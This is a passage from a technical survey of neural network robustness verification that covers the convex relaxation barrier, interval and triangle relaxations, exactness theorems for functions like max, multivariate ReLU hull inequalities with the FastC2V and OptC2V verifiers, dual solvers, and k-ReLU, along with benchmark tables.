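The radii are consistent with this. Among the adversarially trained networks with 100 neurons per layer, the ratio of the attack radius to the certified radius is 1.9 with two layers and 3.7 with nine. On the network with nine layers of 500 neurons, solving only the final linear programmes exactly raises the certified radius by 6%, and also using linear programmes to compute every neuron's bounds adds another 30%. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) also notes that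 relaxation gaps generally grow with the number of layers. Any method that tightens l and u in the early layers helps reduce these gaps.

Relaxing a stable neuron loses no precision, so a verifier can also reduce the loss by making unstable neurons stable. Branch and bound does this by splitting on the sign of a neuron's input. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) describes this as what modern verifiers do by default when linear relaxations are too loose. Splitting also improves the bounds of later layers if the verifier recomputes them for each case.

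These causes overlap, and one loss can have several remedies. In the toy network, either a split at v = 0 or a single joint constraint is enough. Since v + 0.5 is always greater than v, the first neuron's output, y₁, is never below the second's, y₂. Adding y₁ ≥ y₂ to the linear programme gives the exact lower bound of 0.2 on the margin without splitting.

### Later measurements

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, measured the triangle relaxation again on a larger sample. For each network, they used the first 1,000 test images, excluding those it misclassified. Like LP-ALL, their baseline solves linear programmes over the triangles to bound every neuron. The table compares how many images this baseline certified with how many DeepPoly, the bound propagation method equivalent to CROWN, certified. The last column counts the images on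 which an attack failed, and no sound verifier could certify more images than this.

| Network | Training | DeepPoly | Triangle programme | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | ordinary | 160 | 201 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | ordinary | 259 | 307 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | ordinary | 162 | 242 | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | certified | 652 | 743 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | adversarial | 359 | 373 | 482 |

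These results show the same pattern as those from 2019. The triangle programme certifies between a quarter and a third of the images that might be robust with ordinary training, and 89% with certified training. It certifies 77% on the CIFAR-10 network, which did not have certified training, so the barrier's severity varies among networks trained without it. The extra computation also certifies few additional images. On the 9 × 200 network, the linear programmes certified 48 more images than DeepPoly but took an average of 2,825 seconds per image, compared with 5.6 seconds for DeepPoly.

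This study also removes some of the doubt about attacks. On the 6 × 100 network, a tighter relaxation of each neuron over all its inputs certified 429 images, including at least 228 that the triangle programme failed to certify. Those images are therefore robust, so the triangle relaxation caused those failures, regardless of how weak the attack was.

In 2026, Chiu and colleagues tested α-CROWN on several networks, including some from the 2019 study, but with a different input region. Their region was a ball containing every image within a set Euclidean distance of the original. Balls are hard for single-neuron relaxations because boxes fit them badly. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The figures below are percentages of images certified on two small convolutional MNIST networks, with Euclidean radii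 of 0.15 for ordinary training and 0.25 for adversarial training.

| Method | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 3 | 0 |
| β-CROWN, which adds branch and bound | 29.5 | 2.5 |
| New method without branch and bound | 69 | 90.5 |
| New method with branch and bound | 86.5 | 96.5 |
| Upper limit from attacks | 98 | 98.5 |

The new method of Chiu and colleagues keeps the box but also requires the pre-activations to come from the previous layer through its weight matrix, which preserves many of the dependencies between neurons. On the adversarially trained network, it comes within two points of the limit set by attacks, so nearly all the images that α-CROWN failed to certify were robust. Branch and bound with the older relaxation certified only 2.5% of the images within 150 seconds per image. Chiu and colleagues did not run the full linear programmes of LP-ALL,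 which might have certified somewhat more than α-CROWN, so their figures do not measure the barrier itself on these networks.

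## Which functions can be bounded exactly neuron by neuron

All the gaps measured so far belong to particular networks, and many networks can compute the same function. For example, the triangle relaxation is loose for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), but a network that outputs 0 without using any neurons computes the same function and has no gap. Perhaps every network has an equivalent one that a single-neuron relaxation bounds exactly, in which case the barrier comes only from the choice of network.

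Baader and colleagues studied which functions can be bounded exactly neuron by neuron. In their terms, a network encodes a function if the two agree on every input in the domain. A relaxation is precise for a network if its lower and upper bounds equal the function's minimum and maximum on every box inside the domain. A relaxation that gives exact bounds on one large box but loose bounds on a smaller box inside it is therefore not precise.

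This section concerns continuous piecewise linear functions, whose graphs consist of finitely many flat pieces joined without jumps. Every ReLU network computes such a function, and every such function has a ReLU network that encodes it. The question is whether any of those encodings is also easy to bound.

### Functions of one input

Interval bound propagation is the loosest relaxation that Baader and colleagues considered. It keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and treats the terms of a sum as if they could vary independently. For a ReLU, it maps the interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)], which is exact, but for x − x on [0, 1], it gives the bounds [−1, 1].

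Intervals are nevertheless enough for every monotone function of one input, provided that the encoding is right. Take the function that is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. Two encodings of it are

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

On [−1, 2], intervals bound the first encoding by [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2], and even the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 4/3. In the second encoding, the inner ReLU has the interval [0, 2] and the outer one has [0, 1], which gives the exact result, [0, 1]. This works because x appears only once and every operation either preserves or reverses order, so the ends of the input interval give the ends of the output interval. Baader and colleagues build any increasing function by adding up such steps, one for each linear piece. All the steps are lowest at the left end of the interval and highest at the right end, so adding their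 bounds gives the exact bounds of the sum.

No ReLU network encoding of |x|, which is convex but not monotone, gives exact interval bounds. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved a more general theorem in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. If a ReLU network takes the same value c at two inputs, then some interval strictly between them has c within its computed bounds. The function |x| equals 1 at both −1 and 1, so some interval strictly inside (−1, 1) gets an upper bound of at least 1, although |x| stays below 1 there.

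ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows how this happens. The sum is 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, where one neuron outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. On the smaller interval [−1/2, 1/2], each neuron's output ranges over [0, 1/2], but no input makes both reach 1/2. Interval analysis does not track this dependence, so it adds the two ranges and gives [0, 1], when the exact range is [0, 1/2]. Mirman and colleagues prove by induction over a network's operations that no other encoding avoids this problem.

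The triangle relaxation is precise for the same encoding. On [−1, 1], the upper sides of the two triangles are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to 1, and the lower sides add up to |x|. This works for every convex piecewise linear function of one input. Such a function is a linear term plus one positively weighted ReLU for each kink, and each triangle is the convex hull of its ReLU's graph. With the linear term included, the lower sides add up to the function and the upper sides add up to the straight line between its two ends, so the result is the convex hull of the function's graph.

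Each of these ReLUs can open to the right, as ReLU(x − k), or to the left, as ReLU(k − x), if the linear term changes to compensate. A function with ten kinks therefore has 2^10 = 1,024 encodings of this kind, and the triangle relaxation is precise for all of them. Bound propagation that always uses the lower line y ≥ 0 can also be precise for convex functions, but only with the one encoding in which every ReLU opens away from the minimum. For example, it bounds ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) from below by 0, which is the exact minimum. For −x + 2ReLU(x), which is the same function, its lower bound is −x, which is −1 at x = 1. Always using y ≥ x can be precise for the same class of functions, because ReLU(x) = x + ReLU(−x) swaps the two lines.

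This exponential difference applies to fixed slopes. A tool that optimises its slopes can find the value 1/2, which makes the lower bound on −x + 2ReLU(x) equal to 0.

A relaxation that takes the convex hull of a whole layer is precise for every piecewise linear function of one input, convex or not. One hidden layer can encode any such function, with negative weights where the slope decreases. The network's output is then linear in the input and the hidden layer's outputs, so its bounds over the convex hull are exact.

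The table combines the results of Baader and colleagues with earlier results on intervals. "Yes" means every function in the class has an encoding for which the relaxation is precise, and "no" means at least one function has no such encoding.

| Inputs | Relaxation | Monotone | Convex | Monotone and convex | All piecewise linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Intervals | yes | no | yes | no |
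| One | One fixed lower line | yes | yes | yes | open |
| One | Triangle | yes | yes | yes | open |
| One | Whole layer jointly | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Two or more | Triangle | no | no | no | no |

The open cases are functions that are not monotone and are neither convex nor concave. Adding triangle relaxations does not generally give exact bounds for them, because a convex term and a concave term can reach their relaxed extremes at an input where the true sum has no extreme. The value 4/3 above is an example. Nesting the ReLUs fixed the problem there, but that construction relied on the function being monotone.

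### The maximum of two inputs

The last row of the table is surprising because functions that are monotone in every input are easy to bound without any relaxation. If a function increases in both inputs, its minimum over a box is at the lower left corner and its maximum at the upper right, so two evaluations are enough. The function max(x₁, x₂) is monotone in this way and also convex, yet the triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 3/2 instead of 1 for its one-neuron encoding on [0, 1]². Baader and colleagues proved in four steps that no finite network, however large, makes the triangle relaxation precise for max.

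The first step is to find a small region in which the network is simple. A finite network has finitely many ReLUs, so the lines along which they switch cut the plane into finitely many pieces. Apart from any that lie along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, these lines meet it at only finitely many points. Some point on the diagonal therefore has a box around it in which every ReLU is either stable (always active or always inactive) or switches exactly on the diagonal. If the box is small enough, the verifier's pre-activation bounds also prove that the stable ReLUs are stable, because these bounds approach the exact values as the box shrinks to a point. Shifting and rescaling the coordinates turns this box into [−1, 1]², with the chosen point at the origin.

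The second step puts the network into a normal form on that box. The affine layers absorb the stable ReLUs, leaving an affine function of the inputs plus weighted ReLUs. These remaining ReLUs may be nested, and they all switch at z = 0, where z = x₁ − x₂.

Two replacement rules then collapse the nested ReLUs into one. A weighted sum of ReLUs that switch at z = 0 has a single kink there, so it equals γz + αReLU(z) for some numbers γ and α. For instance,

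ReLU(2z) + ReLU(−z) = −z + 3ReLU(z)

Applying another ReLU to an expression of this form gives an expression of the same form, because the result still has at most one kink, at z = 0. Repeating the two rules layer by layer reduces the network to

b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + αReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The replacements leave the function unchanged and never loosen the triangle bounds. A linear term plus one triangle gives the convex hull of the expression's graph over z, and no convex relaxation of the longer expression can be tighter. So if the triangle relaxation were precise for the original network, it would also be precise for the small one.

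The last step compares the small network with max, which fixes all its weights. The value at the origin is 0, so b = 0. Where x₁ < x₂ the output must be x₂, so w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. Where x₁ > x₂ it must be x₁, so α = 1. The network is therefore x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the encoding for which the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3/2 on [0, 1]². The true maximum is 1, so the triangle relaxation was not precise for the original network either.

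Undoing the rescaling shows that the triangle bound exceeds the true maximum by at least s/2 on a square of side s that lies in the small region and has two corners on the diagonal. This is true of any network that encodes max, but a larger network may have only very small regions of this kind, so the theorem sets no minimum on the error.

The result also covers every relaxation looser than the triangle, including interval bounds and bound propagation with one linear lower bound per neuron. It does not extend to multi-neuron relaxations, since Mao and colleagues proved that every piecewise linear function, with any number of inputs, has an encoding that some layerwise multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly.

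### One box or all boxes

The theorem rules out a network with exact bounds on all boxes at once. On a single box, exact bounds are easy to get, even from intervals. Let v = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) be the usual encoding of max, and add one more neuron:

1 − ReLU(1 − v)

On [0, 1]², v is at most 1, so 1 − v is nonnegative and the new expression equals v. The network still computes max on this box, and its interval bounds are as follows.

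| Quantity | Interval on [0, 1]² | Interval on [0, 1/2]² |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | [−1, 1] | [−1/2, 1/2] |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | [0, 1] | [0, 1/2] |
| v | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |
| 1 − v | [−1, 1] | [0, 1] |
| ReLU(1 − v) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − v) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

The bounds on the large box are exact. Interval analysis still gives v an upper bound of 2, which is too high, but the extra neuron clips every value above 1 to 1.

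On the smaller box [0, 1/2]², the true range is [0, 1/2], and the clip at 1 is too high to tighten the bounds. Intervals give an upper bound of 1. The triangle relaxation gives 3/4, because it bounds v by 3/4, which makes the clipping neuron stable. Its error of 1/4 is half the side of the box. Clipping at 1/2 would make the bounds exact on the small box, but the network would no longer compute max on the large one.

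The same trick works for any continuous piecewise linear function on any one box. If the function's minimum there is m and its maximum is M, a network can clip its output at both values, which makes the interval bounds exactly [m, M]. But building this network requires knowing m and M, and finding them is the verification problem itself. Exactness on one box chosen in advance is therefore too weak a requirement to distinguish between relaxations, which is a good reason to define "precise" over all boxes. However, a robustness property concerns only one box per image and requires only that the margin be positive, so the theorem about max does not make any particular robustness property unprovable.

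### Nearly exact on all boxes

A network can also clip at many levels, and this gives nearly exact bounds on every box. For |x| on [−1, 1], divide the heights from 0 to 1 into N slices and let the k-th neuron group, with k running from 0 to N − 1, compute the part of |x| that falls in its slice:

1/N − ReLU(1/N − ReLU(x − k/N) − ReLU(−x − k/N))

The N groups add up to |x| exactly and use 3N ReLUs. On an interval that does not contain 0, the function is monotone and the interval bounds are exact. On an interval that contains 0, only the upper bound can be wrong. Slices entirely below the true maximum correctly contribute their full height, and slices above it contribute 0. Only the slice that contains the maximum can contribute too much, and the clip limits the excess to 1/(2N). With two slices, for example, the interval [−1/4, 1/4] gets an upper bound of 1/2, which is 1/4 too high. Adding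 slices can make the worst error as small as desired, but by the theorem of Mirman and colleagues, no finite number of slices makes it zero.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) uses slicing to prove a general theorem. For every continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and every δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function to within δ and has interval bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region. Each slice has height δ/2, and at most four slices contribute to the error, two at each end of the range. The theorem also holds for the triangle relaxation, which is at least as tight as intervals. So for max, too, a network can come arbitrarily close to exact bounds on all boxes.

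The difference between exact and nearly exact bounds also explains a result about classifiers. Mirman and colleagues consider three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with the labels −1, 1 and −1. The function 1 − |x| has the right sign at every distance less than 1 from each point, yet no single network lets intervals certify all those distances. Such a network would have to output 0 at both −1 and 1, and some interval strictly between them would then have 0 within its bounds. For any one radius r below 1, however, the margin of 1 − |x| is at least 1 − r, so intervals can certify that radius for a network with an error δ smaller than 1 − r.

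These constructions need more than one hidden layer, whereas ordinary approximation of continuous functions needs only one. Mirman and colleagues considered points spaced 2 apart, at which the network outputs −1 and 1 alternately. If there are at least ⌈2/r⌉ + 5 points, or nine for r = 1/2, interval analysis cannot certify a radius of r around all of them for any network with one hidden layer. Once a ReLU switches on, its output keeps growing, so other ReLUs must cancel its slope to make the function turn around. Interval analysis misses this cancellation because it adds the sizes of the slopes. *Expressivity of Certified Neural Networks* (2024) describes networks with one hidden layer as not being universal approximators under interval analysis.

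The larger obstacle is the size of the network. For a function of d inputs, Baader, Mirman and Vechev lay a grid over the region and may need a small subnetwork for every box with corners on the grid. With M steps in each direction there are more than (M²/2)^d such boxes, far too many for an image. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to sigmoid, tanh and other common activation functions, and then proves that no efficient construction exists. If one did, it could quickly convert a given network into one with nearly exact interval bounds, and a single pass of interval arithmetic would then approximate the original's range. But for networks with outputs between 0 and 1, approximating the range to within any δ below 1/2 is harder than any NP-complete problem, assuming that coNP is not contained in NP. (For δ of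 1/2 or more, a guess of 1/2 is always close enough.)

All these limits also assume real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that the remaining error disappears in the floating-point arithmetic that computers use. For any target function rounded to floating-point values, including |x| and max, some network has interval bounds that are exact on every box of floating-point inputs between −1 and 1. The impossibility proof for max does not carry over because it needs boxes small enough to isolate a piece of the diagonal, however large the network is, and there are only finitely many boxes of floating-point inputs. Rounding is also a nonlinear operation, so the theorem holds even if the activation function is the identity, although over the real numbers such a network can compute only affine functions.

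## Relaxing one neuron over all of its inputs

For max(x₁, x₂), the triangle is loose because it constrains the neuron's output only through the difference x₁ − x₂. Changing the network can't remove this error on every box, but changing the relaxation can. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* takes the convex hull of all points (x, y) with

L ≤ x ≤ U and y = ReLU(w·x + b)

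where x is the vector of all the neuron's inputs, w its weights, b its constant, and L and U the known bounds on the inputs. In the first layer, x is the network's input. In later layers, it is the output of the previous layer. The triangle is instead the hull over the interval of the single number w·x + b.

The 2018 work used this hull to speed up mixed-integer solvers. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues rewrote it without the on/off variable z so that linear programmes and bound propagation could use it too. The hull improves on the triangle only in its upper bounds on y. The lower bounds, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ w·x + b, are the same in both because a ReLU of an affine function is convex.

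### The maximum of two numbers again

Let y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) on the square [0, 1]². The output is 1 at the corner (1, 0) and 0 at the other three corners. Two inequalities describe the upper side of the hull:

y ≤ x₁

y ≤ 1 − x₂

Both bounds are sound, because subtracting x₂ ≥ 0 from x₁ cannot increase it, and x₁ is at most 1. The triangle's upper line, y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, is the average of the two, so it follows from them. It is weaker than the two together everywhere except on the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where all three are equal.

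The network's output is x₂ + y. The second inequality gives x₂ + y ≤ 1, the true maximum, whereas the triangle relaxation gave 3/2. The new relaxation gives exact output bounds on every box, because the output is linear in x₁, x₂ and y, and the convex hull gives exact bounds for linear functions. No finite network is precise for max under the triangle relaxation, but this one-neuron network is precise for max under the new one.

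### The upper inequalities

For each input i, let the low end pᵢ be the endpoint of its range that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest, and the high end qᵢ the endpoint that makes it largest. If wᵢ is negative, pᵢ is the larger number. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their low ends and the others are at their high ends.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues proved that the hull of an unstable neuron has one upper inequality for each pair (I, h) such that ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and ℓ(I ∪ {h}) < 0:

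y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ) + ℓ(I) · (x_h − p_h)/(q_h − p_h)

The sum runs over the inputs in I. The conditions mean that the neuron is on at the corner defined by I, and that moving input h to its low end as well turns the neuron off. Inputs in I have their full weights, h has a reduced weight, and the other inputs do not appear.

In the example, the low ends are x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so ℓ(∅) = 1, ℓ({1}) = ℓ({2}) = 0 and ℓ({1, 2}) = −1. Two pairs qualify, I = {1} with h = 2, which gives y ≤ x₁, and I = {2} with h = 1, which gives y ≤ 1 − x₂. The last term is zero in both because ℓ(I) = 0.

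Each pair corresponds to an edge of the input box with the neuron on at one end and off at the other. A neuron with d nonzero weights has at least d such edges and at most

⌈d/2⌉ · C(d, ⌈d/2⌉)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from d. A neuron that switches on when at least half of its inputs are high reaches the maximum. That is 2 inequalities for two inputs, 1,260 for ten, and about 5 × 10³⁰ for a hundred.

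None of these inequalities is redundant, so no shorter list in the same variables describes the hull. Extra variables allow a short description, but it gives every neuron its own copy of all its inputs. A layer of 100 neurons fed by another layer of 100 then needs 10,100 continuous variables instead of 100.

The gain over the triangle can grow with the number of inputs. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations* gives the example of a neuron that adds up n inputs, each between −1 and 1, with n even. At the corner where the inputs alternate between 1 and −1, the pre-activation and the true output are both 0. The hull is exact at corners, so it allows only 0 there, while the triangle allows anything up to n/2, or 50 for 100 inputs.

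### Why sorting the inputs is enough

The upper side of the hull at a point x is the largest average output over all the ways of writing x as a weighted average of corners. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ corners, and finding this largest average is hard for a general function. It is easy for a ReLU because the negative of the output is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns as more inputs go high. Raising one input from its low end to its high end adds more to the output when the other inputs are already high, because the neuron may be off until then.

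For such functions, the best weighted average always uses corners along a single path. Let tᵢ = (xᵢ − pᵢ)/(qᵢ − pᵢ) be the position of input i between its low end (0) and its high end (1). The path starts at the corner where every input is low and raises the inputs one at a time, from largest tᵢ to smallest. The linear function that matches the neuron's output at all n + 1 corners on the path gives the upper side of the hull at x.

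Each of the n! possible orders gives a linear function, but for a ReLU most of these functions coincide. Along the path, the output stays at 0 until some input h turns the neuron on. Inputs raised before h contribute nothing, h contributes ℓ(I), where I is the set of inputs raised after h, and each input in I contributes its full weight. The function therefore depends only on h and I, not on the order of the inputs before or after h. With ten inputs, this reduces 3,628,800 orders to at most 1,260 inequalities.

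### Finding the most violated inequality

A verifier can avoid writing down all the inequalities by solving the relaxation with a few of them, looking for one that the solution violates, adding it and solving again. An inequality added this way is called a cutting plane.

The algorithm for finding the most violated inequality starts with every input at its high end and I empty. It adds inputs to I in increasing order of t for as long as ℓ(I) stays at or above 0. The first input that would make ℓ(I) negative is h. Sorting takes most of the time, so the running time is proportional to n log n. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also prove that the search can run in time proportional to n, by treating it as a knapsack problem in which items can be split and solving that with a weighted median. Their code uses the sorting version.

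In the max example, the linear programme over the triangle has its optimum at x₁ = x₂ = 1 with y = 1/2. Here t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 0, so input 2 goes into I first, leaving ℓ at 0. Adding input 1 would make ℓ negative, so h = 1. The resulting cut is y ≤ 1 − x₂, which forces y to 0 at this point. This cut alone makes the upper bound exact.

A linear programme with exponentially many constraints can be solved in polynomial time if a violated constraint can always be found in polynomial time. The quick search does this, so the full relaxation, with every inequality for every neuron, can also be solved in polynomial time.

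### FastC2V and OptC2V

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on these inequalities. One of them, FastC2V, is a form of bound propagation. It first computes an ordinary DeepPoly bound and records the input at which the resulting linear function is worst. It then runs forward from that input, setting each neuron to the value given by the line that the backward pass used for it. The result is a complete solution of the relaxed problem. If this solution violates a hull inequality at some neuron, FastC2V replaces the neuron's upper line with the most violated inequality, repeats the backward pass, and keeps the better of the two bounds.

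In a worked example with two inputs and four ReLUs, the true maximum output is 3. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 4.5 and DeepPoly gives 4. Replacing one upper line lowers the bound to about 3.83.

The replacement does not always help, because FastC2V keeps only one upper line per neuron, and a single hull inequality can be looser than the triangle's line at some inputs. For ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at x₁ = x₂ = 1, the hull inequality y ≤ x₁ allows an output of 1, while the triangle allows at most 1/2. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found that further rounds of replacement brought no improvement, and suggested that this tradeoff may be why.

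OptC2V avoids the problem by keeping all the constraints. To bound a neuron, it solves the linear programme over the triangles, then runs three rounds of adding the most violated hull inequality for every earlier neuron and solving again. It repeats this for each neuron in turn, which makes it much slower.

The table compares the two methods with the linear programme over the triangles on the ERAN networks, a public set of verification benchmarks. Each entry gives the number of images certified and the average time per image in seconds. The images are the same sample as in the earlier comparison with DeepPoly.

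| Network | Triangle programme | FastC2V | OptC2V |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 100 | 201 (51 s) | 279 (9 s) | 429 (137 s) |
| MNIST, 9 × 100 | 223 (386 s) | 269 (19 s) | 384 (759 s) |
| MNIST, 6 × 200 | 344 (218 s) | 477 (25 s) | 601 (403 s) |
| MNIST, 9 × 200 | 307 (2,825 s) | 392 (57 s) | 528 (3,451 s) |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 242 (23 s) | 274 (5 s) | 436 (55 s) |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 743 (25 s) | 691 (16 s) | 771 (102 s) |
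| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 373 (38 s) | 390 (15 s) | 398 (105 s) |

FastC2V certified more images than the triangle programme on six of the seven networks. The exception was the large convolutional network, which had certified training and for which the triangles were already fairly tight. FastC2V was faster on all seven networks, and about 50 times as fast on the 9 × 200 network.

OptC2V certified the most images on every network. It certified between 23% and 46% of the images that the triangle programme failed to certify and for which an attack found no adversarial example. Most of these images remained uncertified, although some of them may not be robust. With the extra inequalities, the computation took 1.2 to 2.8 times as long on six networks and about four times as long on the large convolutional one.

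On the convolutional networks, very small weights made the linear programmes numerically unstable, so Tjandraatmadja and colleagues set weights and bounds below 10⁻⁵ to zero. The linear-programming certificates for those networks are therefore, strictly speaking, for a slightly different problem.

### Dual solvers for larger networks

General-purpose solvers for linear programmes become slow as networks grow, and adding cuts slows them further. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) designed two solvers for the same relaxation that run on graphics processors. Both are dual methods, so they search over multipliers and have a sound bound whenever they stop. However, each inequality needs its own multiplier, so the number of multipliers is again exponential.

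Their first solver, Active Set, keeps most multipliers at zero. It starts with the multipliers of the triangle relaxation and improves them by gradient steps. Periodically, it uses the fast search to find the most violated hull inequalities and adds their multipliers to the set it optimises. Each addition uses more memory, so De Palma and colleagues stopped at seven inequalities per neuron in their experiments on bounds.

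Saddle Point, the other solver, can use all the inequalities without storing a multiplier for each. The multipliers affect the bound only through a few sums per neuron, so the solver stores those sums instead. Each step brings in at most one inequality per neuron, so updating the sums takes little computation. But the solver has to cap the size of the multipliers, and caps that are too low loosen the bound.

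De Palma and colleagues first compared bounds on a CIFAR-10 network trained in the standard way. The baseline was Gurobi, a commercial solver, with one hull inequality added per neuron. After 600 steps, Active Set gave better average bounds than Gurobi in about a twentieth of the time. It also beat Gurobi when both ran on CPUs, so its advantage did not come only from hardware.

They then used the solvers inside branch and bound on 100 properties for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, with a one-hour limit. All the properties were true, with radii tuned to make them difficult. The table gives averages for the smallest network, which has 3,172 ReLUs. The rows marked "mixed" use the triangle on subproblems that look easy and the tighter bound on the rest.

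| Bounding method | Time (s) | Subproblems | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, dual solver | 827 | 68,582 | 19% |
| Active Set, 100 steps | 422 | 9,472 | 7% |
| Active Set, 600 steps, mixed | 360 | 4,806 | 6% |
| Active Set, 1,650 steps, mixed | 463 | 7,484 | 6% |
| Saddle Point, 4,000 steps, mixed | 435 | 4,860 | 7% |
| Gurobi, triangle and one cut per neuron, mixed | 949 | 1,572 | 15% |

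Even 100 steps on the tighter relaxation cut the number of subproblems by a factor of seven and halved the average time. More steps helped only up to a point. Gurobi needed the fewest subproblems but was the slowest because each bound took so long to compute. With 100 steps of Active Set, timeouts fell from 12% to 3% on the wider of the two larger networks and from 4% to 2% on the deeper one.

Adding the same inequalities to a mixed-integer solver, as in the 2018 work, did much worse at this scale, timing out on 64% to 91% of the properties, although it had brought large speed-ups on small MNIST networks. ERAN, a verification toolbox, timed out on slightly fewer properties than Active Set on two of the three networks, but its average times were longer on all three.

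### Whether this is a single-neuron relaxation

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues and De Palma and colleagues both call this a single-neuron relaxation. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues use the term for any relaxation that handles one ReLU at a time, and they say that theirs bypasses the convex relaxation barrier while staying in that class. This does not conflict with Salman and colleagues, who proved that no single-neuron relaxation can pass the barrier with the same pre-activation bounds, because their theorem covers only relaxations in which each constraint links a neuron's output to its own pre-activation alone.

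Constraints could also be classified by the number of variables they contain. In a hidden layer, the inputs x are outputs of other neurons, so a hull inequality would usually count as a multi-neuron constraint. The name "multivariate relaxation of one neuron" avoids this ambiguity. The relaxation covers one output and many inputs, and it does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

### What the relaxation still ignores

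The hull is the best possible relaxation of a neuron whose inputs can take every combination of values in their box. This holds for the first layer when the input region is a box. In later layers, the inputs depend on each other, and the maximum of three numbers shows the effect:

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y₂ = ReLU(x₂ + y₁ − x₃)

max(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₃ + y₂

Let each x lie in [0, 1]. The second neuron's inputs are x₂, y₁ and x₃, each between 0 and 1, and its hull has three upper inequalities: y₂ ≤ x₂ + y₁, y₂ ≤ x₂ + 1 − x₃ and y₂ ≤ y₁ + 1 − x₃. They allow y₂ = 1/2 at x₂ = y₁ = 1/2 and x₃ = 1, which makes the output 3/2. This is better than the 1.9 that two triangles give, but still above the true maximum of 1, because the second hull has to include the case x₂ = y₁ = 1. That case cannot occur, since y₁ ≤ 1 − x₂.

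The hull over a box can be looser than the triangle at some points. In the same example, the box alone gives the second pre-activation an upper bound of 2, while a linear programme that includes the first neuron's hull lowers it to 1. With this upper bound of 1, the triangle requires y₂ ≤ 3/4 at x₂ = y₁ = x₃ = 1/2, while the three hull inequalities allow y₂ to reach 1. De Palma and colleagues noticed this problem in the original formulation and added the pre-activation bounds, so their relaxation is always at least as tight as the triangle.

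The relaxation also does not capture how the outputs of different neurons depend on each other. In the toy network from the first section, each neuron has only one input, v, so the hull over all its inputs is just the triangle. The bound stays at −0.05, and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) still gets the range [−1/2, 1/2]. Only a constraint that involves both outputs, as in the next section's joint relaxations, can tighten these bounds.

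The affine-image method of Chiu and colleagues keeps some of both kinds of dependence. It computes one linear lower bound on the weighted sum of a whole layer's outputs. The bound has to hold only for pre-activations of the form Wx + b, where W is the layer's weight matrix and the same x, from an ellipsoid around the previous layer's outputs, produces all of them. Computing the best such bound would require solving a large semidefinite programme at every step, so Chiu and colleagues replace the programme's main condition with a stricter one that is easier to check. The resulting bound is still sound but not the best possible.

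On a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the method certified 51.5% of images without branch and bound, taking 21 seconds per image. β-CROWN certified 24% with branch and bound, and attacks showed that no method could certify more than 75.5%. These tests used Euclidean balls as input regions. Chiu and colleagues also derive a version for boxes, but they report no experiments with it and no comparison with FastC2V or OptC2V, so it is unclear which approach gives tighter bounds on boxes, which most benchmarks use.

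## Relaxing several ReLUs together with k-ReLU

In the toy network, the first neuron's output is never below the second's. This fact is lost when the triangle relaxation is applied to each neuron separately. *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir et al., 2019) introduced k-ReLU, which can keep it by relaxing groups of k neurons in the same layer jointly.

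### The best joint relaxation of a layer

Suppose a verifier has already computed a convex set S that contains all reachable values of the network's variables up to a layer's pre-activations. The layer has n unstable neurons with inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ. A sign pattern fixes each neuron as active (xᵢ ≥ 0 and yᵢ = xᵢ) or inactive (xᵢ ≤ 0 and yᵢ = 0).

Adding one pattern's constraints to S gives a convex piece. The union of the pieces for all 2ⁿ patterns is exactly the set of points where x is allowed by S and y is the true output. The tightest joint convex relaxation is the convex hull of this union, since any convex set that contains the pieces also contains their hull.

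For the toy network, S is the segment of pairs (v + 0.5, v) with v between −1 and 1. The signs change at v = −0.5 and v = 0, so the pieces are three segments with ends at v = −1, −0.5, 0 and 1. The margin is linear in the two outputs, so its minimum over the hull is at one of these four points. The margins there are 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7, and the joint relaxation therefore gives the exact bound of 0.2. (In deeper networks, even this relaxation can leave a gap, as Mao and colleagues proved.)

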